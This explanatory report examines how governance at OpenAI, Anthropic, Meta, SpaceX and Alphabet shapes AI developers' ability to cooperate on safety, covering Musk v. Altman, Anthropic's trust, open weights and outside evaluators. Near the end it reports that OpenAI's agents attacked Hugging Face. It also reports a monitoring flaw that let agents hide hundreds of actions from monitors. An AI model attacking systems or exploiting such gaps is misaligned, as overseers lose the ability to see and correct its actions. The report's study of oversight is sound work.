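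According to TechCrunch, Christiano wrote on joining that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He thought OpenAI could reduce that risk considerably if it rose to the challenge. The Foundation called him "an independent voice" and said that its governance was stronger with people who challenge prevailing assumptions. He makes it easier for the committee to ask the right technical questions, but he is only one part-time member.

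Not For Private Gain also checked OpenAI's record on each of the 20 concessions. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on another eight, where there was no public sign of a breach. It judged three potentially breached: the mission-only rule, the support for the nonprofit and the independence of the company's directors. One was partly met, one was uncertain and two were not yet due. The critics had little direct evidence of wrongdoing, and they could not confirm that OpenAI was honouring nearly half of the concessions. One of the two not yet due was a public annual report on the company's progress towards its mission. In September the first report was due within weeks, and OpenAI had not published it.

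### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk sued to enforce the mission. He had given OpenAI $38 million, and he alleged that Altman and Brockman had used a charity's money to build a business worth $800 billion. His main claims were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, meaning the misuse of assets given for a charitable purpose. He also accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. An expert witness for Musk attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations.

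The trial lasted three weeks in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, accepted that the nonprofit still owned about a quarter of the business but compared it to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. He also questioned Brockman about having written in his journal that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused and tried to merge it into his car company, Tesla. OpenAI's lawyers called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor of xAI, which Musk had founded before he sued.

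The jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim and filed his federal lawsuit in August 2024, so the cut-off was August 2021, the first of several dates listed in IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. OpenAI argued that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was complete, or at least visible to him, only after Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and said substantial evidence supported it.

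The jurors answered only questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026). They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Microsoft had helped. The verdict therefore set no limit on how far a charity may commercialise its work. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, called the finding "a substantive one" because, he argued, it showed that Musk had saved up his claims to use against a competitor. The verdict does support OpenAI's account of the timing.

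Musk would normally have to wait until the whole case ended to appeal, so on 19 May he asked the judge for an early final judgment on these claims. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary written after 10 August, reported that she had not granted the request and that Musk had not yet filed an appeal. xAI had filed an appeal, but in a separate lawsuit about trade secrets. Musk and xAI were still pursuing claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had restricted competition, for example by limiting investors' freedom to back rivals. OpenAI had counterclaims against them for unfair competition. In July, the judge appointed a mediator to seek a settlement, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*.

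The case shows why a rival is poorly placed to enforce another developer's mission. Musk may have been right about OpenAI and still have wanted to damage a competitor, and OpenAI could easily answer his criticism by pointing to that possible motive. California's attorney general declined to join his lawsuit in 2025. The attorneys general are better placed to enforce OpenAI's promises because they do not compete with it and the agreements they negotiated give them continuing authority over it.

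### Whether rivals can trust the arrangement

Nonprofit control helps a rival trust OpenAI only if it might stop something that OpenAI's managers want to do. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40% chance that the managers would be careful without supervision, and that it needs to be 50% sure of OpenAI's caution before it will be careful itself, as in the assurance game described earlier. If the SSC would stop a share *x* of careless plans, the rival's estimate becomes

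0.4 + 0.6*x*.

This is above 50% if the committee would stop more than one careless plan in six, which a committee with the power to halt any release could easily do. But a rival has almost no way to estimate how many it would stop. The rival knows of two formal delays, but not their dates or the reasons for them, and has seen no sign that managers objected. It also knows that three of the four directors who opposed Altman in 2023 had left the board within a week, and the committee's members know this too.

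The nonprofit has probably made OpenAI slightly easier to trust than it would be as an ordinary company. The SSC can refuse a release, directors are not allowed to weigh profit against safety, and the attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the agreements. Before November 2023, a rival could reasonably have thought the nonprofit's control was much stronger. Since then, any promise that depends on the nonprofit also depends on whether the staff, Microsoft and investors will accept what it decides. The planned listing could add public shareholders to that group, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's rights will survive the listing.

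OpenAI could help rivals judge how well the committee's veto works by publishing when the committee delayed a model and why. This would do little harm to its business if it first removed commercially sensitive details. A case in which the committee overruled the managers would be especially informative, because rivals could see that the veto works when the company resists.

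## Benefit corporations, trusts and founder control

OpenAI answers to a charity, while Meta and SpaceX each answer to a founder, Google DeepMind to a parent company, and Anthropic to both a trust and a group of founders. A rival considering an agreement with one of these companies that requires sacrifices needs to know who can commit the company to it and who can later withdraw.

An ideal partner would find it easy to make a promise and hard to break it, but the same people usually control both decisions. Suppose a chief executive with sole control would accept a fair agreement 80% of the time and break it 30% of the time. If an independent body also had to approve each decision, and approved 90% of acceptances and half of proposed breaches, the company would accept 72% of the time and break its word 15% of the time. The second body halves the risk of a breach and makes the company only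 slightly less likely to accept, provided that the chief executive doesn't choose its members.

### Public benefit corporations

In an ordinary Delaware corporation, directors who want to help the public need a business reason for doing so. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge ruled against the controlling shareholders of the classified-ads site Craigslist, who had tried to stop eBay, a minority shareholder, from ever changing the site's community-minded culture. The judge held that directors of a for-profit company could not defend a policy of deliberately not maximising shareholder value. But courts rarely second-guess directors who offer a business reason, and avoiding a disastrous accident is a good one.

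Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013 for companies that wanted more freedom, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. A PBC must report on its progress towards its public benefit at least once every two years, but no independent auditor has to check the report. The law lets directors decide how to balance that benefit against profit. Anthropic told investors that its directors are safe from liability if they make informed, disinterested decisions that consider every interest they have to balance. If two boards were offered the same pause, one could accept and the other refuse without either failing in its duty.

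Only shareholders can sue over this balance, even if the mission exists to benefit the public. They must hold, alone or together, 2% of the stock or $2 million worth of it. Courts have decided very few of these cases, and CNA reports that the online marketplace Etsy gave legal uncertainty as one of its reasons for not becoming a PBC in 2017.

In 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that directors of a public benefit corporation don't have to get the highest reasonable price when they sell the company, which gives the form some practical effect. This could matter for a promise like OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, because directors could merge with a careful rival even if a careless one offered more.

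Shareholders can also vote to remove a company's public benefit status, though only if the directors propose it first. Delaware once required a two-thirds vote, but since 2020 an ordinary majority has been enough unless the company's charter sets a higher bar. The status is therefore safest where different people control the board and the shareholder votes.

Elon Musk's xAI shows how easily a founder-led company can drop benefit corporation status. It registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada in March 2023. By May 2024 it had given up the status without announcing it, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public purpose. A rival that had taken xAI's legal form as a sign of restraint would have had no warning of the change. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has no legal duty to balance xAI's stated mission against profit.

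### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and control of its board is divided. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single Class T share, which elects and can remove four of the seven directors. The share pays nothing, carries no vote on general matters and does not expire. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the forum user loops (2026).

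Four of the five trustee seats were filled in October 2026, Lichtenberg reported. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

Anthropic told investors that the trustees have no authority over its daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). They influence the company by choosing directors and giving advice. Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The trustees would therefore learn in advance of a plan to transfer a powerful model to another company, but they might not learn in advance of a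 plan to rush one through testing.

### The founders' share

In the first confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the trust had control and the founders had no special share, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A later draft added a single founders' share, called Class F, which carries 50.1% of the general vote and lets the founders elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose.

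The founders decide by majority how to cast this vote, so any four can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, but Dario Amodei cannot do so alone. If no majority agrees, the share generally votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, which would leave the decision to investors. A Legal 500 contributor who advises companies on such deals had not expected Anthropic to make the public its tie-breaker.

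In most companies with dual-class shares, founders lose votes as they sell or give away stock, but Anthropic's founders do not. Together they own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, roughly an eighth of the company, and each has pledged to give away 80%, which would leave them with about 2.5% of the company. The Class F share would still give them 50.1% of the votes. If their stock instead carried ten votes a share, like the insiders' stock at SpaceX, they would have about 20%.

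This arrangement lets people keep control when they have little left to gain from the share price, which should make it easier for them to accept a costly pause. But they also no longer bear much of the financial cost of their mistakes.

The founders' control has no end date, but it starts to lapse if, for 90 consecutive days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the share. Anthropic takes the share back for nothing after a further 450 days, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, or about a year and a half in all. Public shareholders would then elect the three remaining directors, and the trust would keep its four. KSL reports that the board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to take it over.

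Until then, Anthropic warned in its prospectus, public shareholders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote. Amazon and Google each own stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but their Class N shares carry no votes except where the law requires them. Buying these shares would not give anyone control of the company, including an investor who wanted Anthropic to be more careful.

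### Could the trust stop the founders?

In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks "Who actually gets to say no?" when Anthropic's mission conflicts with its commercial interests. Investors clearly cannot, but it is much less clear whether the trust could refuse something the founders badly wanted.

Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain special matters. The voting weight of these shares depends almost entirely on how much stock each employee has pledged to charity. If Mowshowitz is right, the people the trust would most need to restrain can overrule it. At OpenAI in 2023, the staff sided with the dismissed chief executive, and together they defeated the board.

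When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it called the arrangement an experiment and said that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Outsiders have struggled to find out how such a change would work. loops found no provision for this in the certificate of incorporation in force in early October 2026, and inferred that it was in the trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A second unpublished document, the voting agreement, might require the trust to choose directors in certain ways. A rival can't judge how durable the trust is without knowing these terms.

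The trust has also been slow to use its power. Jay Kreps, one of the directors it chose, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still vacant in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three who were not, and under the rules at the time the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie. For about five months, he could have won a vote even if every director chosen by the trust opposed him.

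Anthropic says its trustees have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four who held seats in October is known mainly for AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Trustees can dismiss a director without being researchers, but they need to recognise when a technical risk justifies doing so.

Anthropic's reply focuses on outside pressure. According to its prospectus, the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and being able to change the trust preserves "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if someone not committed to the mission obtained the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. The trust fills the board seats of both members of the safety and risk committee, the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White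 House official Chris Liddell. On the day Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei promised that the company would not "bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

This addresses the worry that investors could force Anthropic to hurry, but not the critics' worry about a disagreement between the trust and the founders. The founders have strong formal powers, the loyalty of many staff and detailed knowledge from running the company. The trust would have the support of its four directors, if all of them stayed firm. No such disagreement has become public, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how one would end.

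### Founder control at Meta and SpaceX

Meta uses ordinary dual-class shares. If a founder owns a fraction *x* of a company in shares with ten votes each, and everybody else has one vote a share, the founder's part of the vote is

10*x*/(1 + 9*x*).

Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13% of Meta in 2025. This formula gives him 60% of the votes, close to the 61% he actually held. He can elect the whole board, so he can commit Meta to an agreement and later withdraw it. Musk is even more secure at SpaceX, because in effect only he can remove himself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with Anthropic, where seven people share control.

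Defenders of founder control argue that it protects long-term projects from impatient investors, but it also lets a founder overrule investors who want more caution. Activist shareholders tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and Meta resisted them. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. Founder control therefore helps cooperation only if the founder wants to cooperate, and rivals have to judge that one person's character.

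Founder control can also be hard to preserve. In the week Anthropic published its prospectus, a lawsuit in Delaware's Court of Chancery challenged Meta's plan to reorganise its shares, which would keep Zuckerberg in charge. The founders of the internet company Cloudflare were already in the same court over their attempt to add special voting rights seven years after listing. Anthropic avoided this problem by creating its founders' share before it sold any stock to the public.

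### DeepMind inside Alphabet

After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would give them more independence. According to press reports in 2021, one of their ideas was a structure like those nonprofits use. The founders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build. Google refused, and the talks ended in 2021. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind.

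Demis Hassabis gained a larger organisation from the merger, but he still answers to the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. A promise he made to a rival would only express his own wishes unless Alphabet adopted it. The failed negotiations also show how hard it is to add independent control once a parent owns the company, because Alphabet had no obligation to give up power over DeepMind. OpenAI's nonprofit was in a much stronger position in 2025, because it already controlled the business and two attorneys general could object to any change.

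Alphabet's ownership may also make cooperation easier because Alphabet owns part of Anthropic. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) lists it among the companies that bought another $26 billion of stock alongside the public offering. Alphabet's shareholders would therefore share in the profits if Anthropic won the race, which should reduce enmity between the two companies. Google DeepMind's researchers might still care a great deal about who won.

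### An offer of a six-month pause

Suppose every frontier developer is offered an agreement to stop training more capable models for six months. Each company can check that the others have stopped and can keep selling its existing models, and competition law allows the agreement. The table shows how the decision would be made at three of the companies.

| | Anthropic | SpaceX | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
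| Who decides | The chief executive, under a board on which the trust elects four of seven directors | Musk, in practice | Alphabet's chief executive and board; Hassabis can only recommend |
| Under what duty | To balance shareholders' interests, those of people the company affects, and its public benefit | To the company and its shareholders | To the company and its shareholders |
| Who could sue | Over the balance, shareholders with 2% of the stock or $2 million worth | Shareholders, possibly only those above a minimum holding | Any shareholder, after asking the board to act or showing that this would be futile |
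| Who could withdraw | The chief executive and board | Musk | Alphabet's board, which its two founders' votes elect |

Anthropic would probably accept. Amodei said in January that he would favour a slowdown if all competitors did the same, and Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus similarly. Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators on its own, but it wants the rest of its pacing plan to apply across the industry. Such a contract would not normally need a shareholder vote, so the founders' 50.1% would not directly decide the matter. If Amodei refused, all four directors in the trust's seats would have to vote together to overrule the other three. The trustees could replace a director who wavered, though that might take much of the six months.

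A shareholder who sued Anthropic for accepting would have a weak case, because the directors could show that they had weighed all the interests the law requires. A shareholder who sued it for refusing would face the same difficulty, since the law protects either decision if the directors were informed and disinterested. NDTV Profit notes that Anthropic had warned investors that its mission might lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

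Musk could accept the offer for SpaceX in an afternoon and withdraw just as quickly. His earlier support for competitors reviewing one another's models suggests that he might accept, but the share award tied to SpaceX's stock-market value gives him a financial reason to refuse. SpaceX is not a PBC, so its directors would want a business reason for accepting, such as avoiding an accident that would expose the company to enormous claims. Since 2025, Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, has allowed listed companies to require shareholders to own up to 3% of the stock before suing on the company's behalf. At the $1.77 trillion that SpaceX was worth when it listed, a 3% stake would cost about $53 billion.

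Alphabet's directors would need a business reason too, and they could say that a disaster would damage the search and cloud businesses that earn most of its money. Anyone with a single Alphabet share could challenge the decision, though courts would usually defer to the board. The agreement would have to bind all of Alphabet, not just Google DeepMind, or another part of the company could continue the work.

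All three companies could lawfully accept the agreement, and nothing in their structures would force any of them to. The clearest difference is in how many people a rival would then have to trust. At SpaceX it is one person, and at Alphabet it is the two founders, if they chose to intervene. At Anthropic, a withdrawal would need the support of directors whom the trust had chosen, as long as the trust had filled its seats. A large penalty for leaving early would be a stronger protection than any of these, and it would work the same way at every company.

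At OpenAI, the mission-only rule for safety and security matters would probably apply instead.

### What a stock-market listing changes

CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026 and Anthropic on 19 November, in the two largest offerings on record. Neither listing gave public investors control, because each company had already set its voting rules. A listing does change who can sue, what the company must disclose and how much its staff stand to lose.

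Delaware lets shareholders of a benefit corporation sue over how its directors balance their duties if together they own 2% of its shares or, once it is listed, shares worth $2 million. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price of $83 a share, so a 2% stake would cost $22 billion, but since the listing a group has needed only about 24,000 shares to sue. Investors could use this right to argue that Anthropic has sacrificed too much profit, and a campaign group with wealthy supporters could use it to argue that Anthropic has neglected its mission. Either would still have to prove that the directors were uninformed, had a personal interest in the decision or acted in a way no sensible person would approve.

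Listed companies must also publish regular accounts and tell investors about important risks. People who bought shares because of a misleading statement can sue under federal securities law. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. If the company later rushed a model in secret, shareholders could use that promise as evidence in such a lawsuit. Rivals would learn a little more about whether Anthropic was keeping its word, but the accounts would not show how carefully it tested its models.

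Staff may become less willing to accept a pause. Most existing shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days, and the founders and largest holders can't sell for up to a year, although other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. A pause that lowered the share price during these periods would reduce the value of shares that employees couldn't yet sell. The founders' votes would prevent investors from reversing the decision, but they couldn't prevent researchers from leaving for a faster-growing company. Leaving would be less attractive if every rival had also paused.

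The listing also gave Anthropic money to pay for a delay. It had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz quotes reporting that it must pay for much of its cloud computing "regardless of actual usage". About $70 billion falls due within a year, so six months would cost roughly $35 billion if the payments were evenly spread. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and received about $79 billion more from the offering, so it could meet six months of these commitments without earning anything. A pause of several years would be much harder to afford, because Anthropic has agreed to buy computing capacity that only makes sense if its business keeps growing.

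## Openness: weights, research and outside access

Rivals can learn little from a listed company's accounts about how carefully it tests its models, so they need other ways of finding out. A developer can be open by releasing its models' weights, publishing its research, disclosing information about safety and incidents, or giving outside evaluators access to its systems and staff.

Developers are often very open in one way and much less so in another. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, lets anyone download the weights of its Kimi K2.5 model. Anthropic does not release the weights of its Claude models, but it publishes long reports on their risks and has let six outside researchers work inside the company. In *Clopen AI* (2016), the AI safety researcher Viktoriya Krakovna asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, rather than arguing for or against openness as a whole.

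### Bostrom's argument

OpenAI's founders originally presented openness as a safeguard. Musk argued in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examined how openness might affect a race to develop AI.

He starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same algorithm at once. If a developer publishes its code and scientific ideas, others don't have to rediscover them, so the field probably moves a little faster. The effect is less certain if a law or custom makes every company publish, because companies may spend less on research when they can't profit from keeping it secret.

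Bostrom worried more that openness would shrink the leader's lead. If everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front. A leader may then be unable to slow down without losing its place. He imagined a team whose AI works but needs six more months of effort to make it controllable. In a close race, a team that spends those months on control loses the lead to a less careful rival. It also loses the lead if precautions make its AI worse, for example by making it run a hundred times slower. The more developers are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

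In the race model that Bostrom helped develop, a leader that publishes its research and so halves its lead from 0.2 to 0.1 must also halve its safety level. If enmity is 0.5, safety falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

Bostrom thought that openness about safety measures and an organisation's goals was probably good. He favoured letting outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. A leading developer gives up little by publishing a way to catch models that deceive their users, and everyone gains if rivals adopt it. But some safety methods also improve the product. Paul Christiano and others developed the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers partly as safety research, and it made chatbots much more useful. Bostrom also expected researchers to share most safety work even without a general policy of openness, so such a policy would speed up capabilities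 more than safety.

### Open-weight models as a test

Bostrom wrote mainly about code and ideas. Open weights give away more, because they contain the results of the computing power the developer used in training. For example, Cursor, an AI coding tool, built its own model on top of Kimi K2.5, which a Chinese company had released. SpaceX, an American frontier developer, bought Cursor in August 2026, and Cursor has helped to train SpaceX's Grok models, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

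Many other American companies use these models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) gives figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different AI models. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, processed 60% of the tokens (chunks of text) in its American requests. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. OpenRouter's customers probably shop around more than most, which would make 60% too high for the whole market, but the figure also leaves out companies that run open models on their own computers.

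This evidence supports Bostrom's claim that sharing spreads advanced capability. It is weaker evidence about leads at the frontier, since a company that builds on Kimi K2.5 starts near Moonshot's level and still has to overtake the best closed models on its own.

Keeping weights secret doesn't fully protect a lead either, because another developer can train its model on the stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Two committees of the US House of Representatives have accused Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to copy American models this way. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to detect such copying. A shrinking lead is therefore weak evidence that openness caused it to shrink.

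Competition from open models has so far made caution harder for developers, but not impossible. Amodei says that Anthropic first had models of its powerful Mythos class in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In a reply to critics, reprinted in full in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he estimates that this delay probably used up a large part of a lead of several months. If he is right, Anthropic could delay because it had a lead, which is Bostrom's point. But OpenAI and Anthropic also announced delays in the autumn, when customers could already download Chinese models that performed almost as well as the best.

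### The dispute over open weights

A company that keeps a model's weights private can switch the model off, repair it or block a dangerous customer. Once it publishes the weights, copies remain on other people's computers even if the company later finds a problem, and anyone with a copy can retrain the model. Airbnb told the House committees that it valued the "full flexibility" of open-weight models, but that flexibility also lets people train away a model's refusal to help make a weapon.

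One developer that releases its weights can undo the restraint of all the others. If five developers have models with the same dangerous skill, and each independently has a 90% chance of withholding its weights, there is a 41% chance that at least one will release them. With ten developers, the chance is 65%.

Openly released models could weaken the effect of Anthropic's restrictions. Amodei says that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their more permissive models. Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, even when they operate through third countries. If an equally capable model without such filters were free to download, Anthropic's filters would protect the public much less, and its sales ban would hurt the banned companies less.

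Defenders of open weights reply that secrecy is dangerous too. If only a few companies have powerful AI, they can decide who uses it, for what and at what price. Independent researchers can examine an open model closely without its maker's permission, and customers can keep using it if the maker raises prices or goes out of business. Defenders also argue that each release should be compared with what people can already download. By that standard, releasing a fifth model with a given skill does little additional harm. But the same reasoning makes the first release at each new level of skill very important, because it makes later releases at that level easier to justify.

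Bostrom accepted that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI, but he identified a case where it could do the opposite. If all research is secret, each group has to discover everything itself, which strongly favours large groups. If everybody shares their ideas and only one last insight is missing, a small group has a better chance of finding it first and taking control.

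Bostrom argued that AIs built from the same template could all have the same flaw. This is an objection to some people's hope that many AIs, controlled by many different people, will keep one another in check. It applies directly to products that different companies build on one set of open weights.

### Who releases weights

Bostrom mentioned that a company can profit from giving something away if it owns another asset that becomes more valuable as a result. This explains much of the division among developers over releasing weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so it gains when more people run them, and it publishes open-weight models called Nemotron. Microsoft, which sells cloud computing, has released the weights of its small Phi models while also selling access to OpenAI's closed ones. Meta earns its money from advertising, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their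 models, so releasing the best ones would give away their main product.

Some developers have changed position on openness. In July 2024, Zuckerberg argued in a public letter that open source was the best path for AI. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. OpenAI moved slightly the other way in August 2025, when it published weights for two smaller models, its first open language models since 2019. Google also releases weights only for its smaller models. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot have won many foreign customers with open weights, although Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed since 2025.

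### The House report on Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation. They found that Chinese models had become widespread in the American economy and that no American open-weight model matched them on price and performance. This implies that the open-weight models released by Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft fell short.

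The committees looked closely at three companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot. Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the chairmen made 12 recommendations, including banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The government has already excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies. The chairmen also propose a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training.

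Uren likes the programme but finds the committees vague about specific security risks. The committees warn that ordinary tests might miss problems in Chinese models, but he thinks this is true of any AI system. He adds that DoorDash already treats its models' output as untrusted. He is more worried that American developers will lose the market to cheaper models that are good enough.

The programme could complicate cooperation between developers. If "lawful access" means that other companies may train on the answers of closed models, it would legalise within the United States something close to the copying that the committees condemn when Chinese companies do it. Closed developers would lose some of their lead and, by Bostrom's argument, find it harder to slow down. A national programme could limit this by releasing only models well behind the frontier, but those models might not match the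 Chinese ones.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can see confidential information and publish only their conclusions. Rivals can then learn something about how careful a developer is without learning exactly how capable its models are.

The most prominent evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study, run in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators whether or not its rivals did the same, comparing these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would also widen evaluators' access.

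Anthropic had begun giving METR employee-level access by 15 October. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three levels of access. Groups at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Groups at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. Only METR has the highest level.

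The terms of a review determine how much outsiders can learn from it. The table compares four arrangements from 2026.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators could see | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents (July to August) | Internal code, documents and some staff, with an escort and on OpenAI's devices | Evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and they could not independently disclose redactions |
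| Anthropic's misalignment risk (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part |
| Anthropic's automation of AI research (November) | The internal report and extensive other private data | Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could disclose that it had |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic (from October) | Systems and staff, much as an employee would | Anthropic can redact only listed categories, such as customer data, and METR can publicly dispute its choices |

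The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's AI monitoring system. They found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Earlier, in March, a METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring and also found new weaknesses.

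METR's October review shows the limits of working from documents. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI systems was low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that this was correct. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

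METR's reviewers could confirm that Anthropic's conclusion was plausible given what the report said, but not that the report was accurate or complete, because they saw nothing else. They were also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and METR says its own conclusions did not change before publication.

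The November review went deeper. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time from AI that automates AI research, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An accompanying METR study estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz particularly regretted the redaction of METR's analysis of what might slow this progress.

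Rivals therefore learned that Anthropic was speeding up, but they did not learn all the reasons for thinking the danger was low. This could encourage a rival to hurry, much as Sputnik spurred the United States.

METR has shown that it will criticise a company that gives it access. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it for money. METR's supporters pledged about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But an evaluator depends on the company for access, which the company could decline to renew under these voluntary arrangements.

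Developers have reason to be cautious about outside access, since evaluators who work in several companies might carry secrets between them. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who will speak frankly to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He says OpenAI told him only that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. He wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing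 of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

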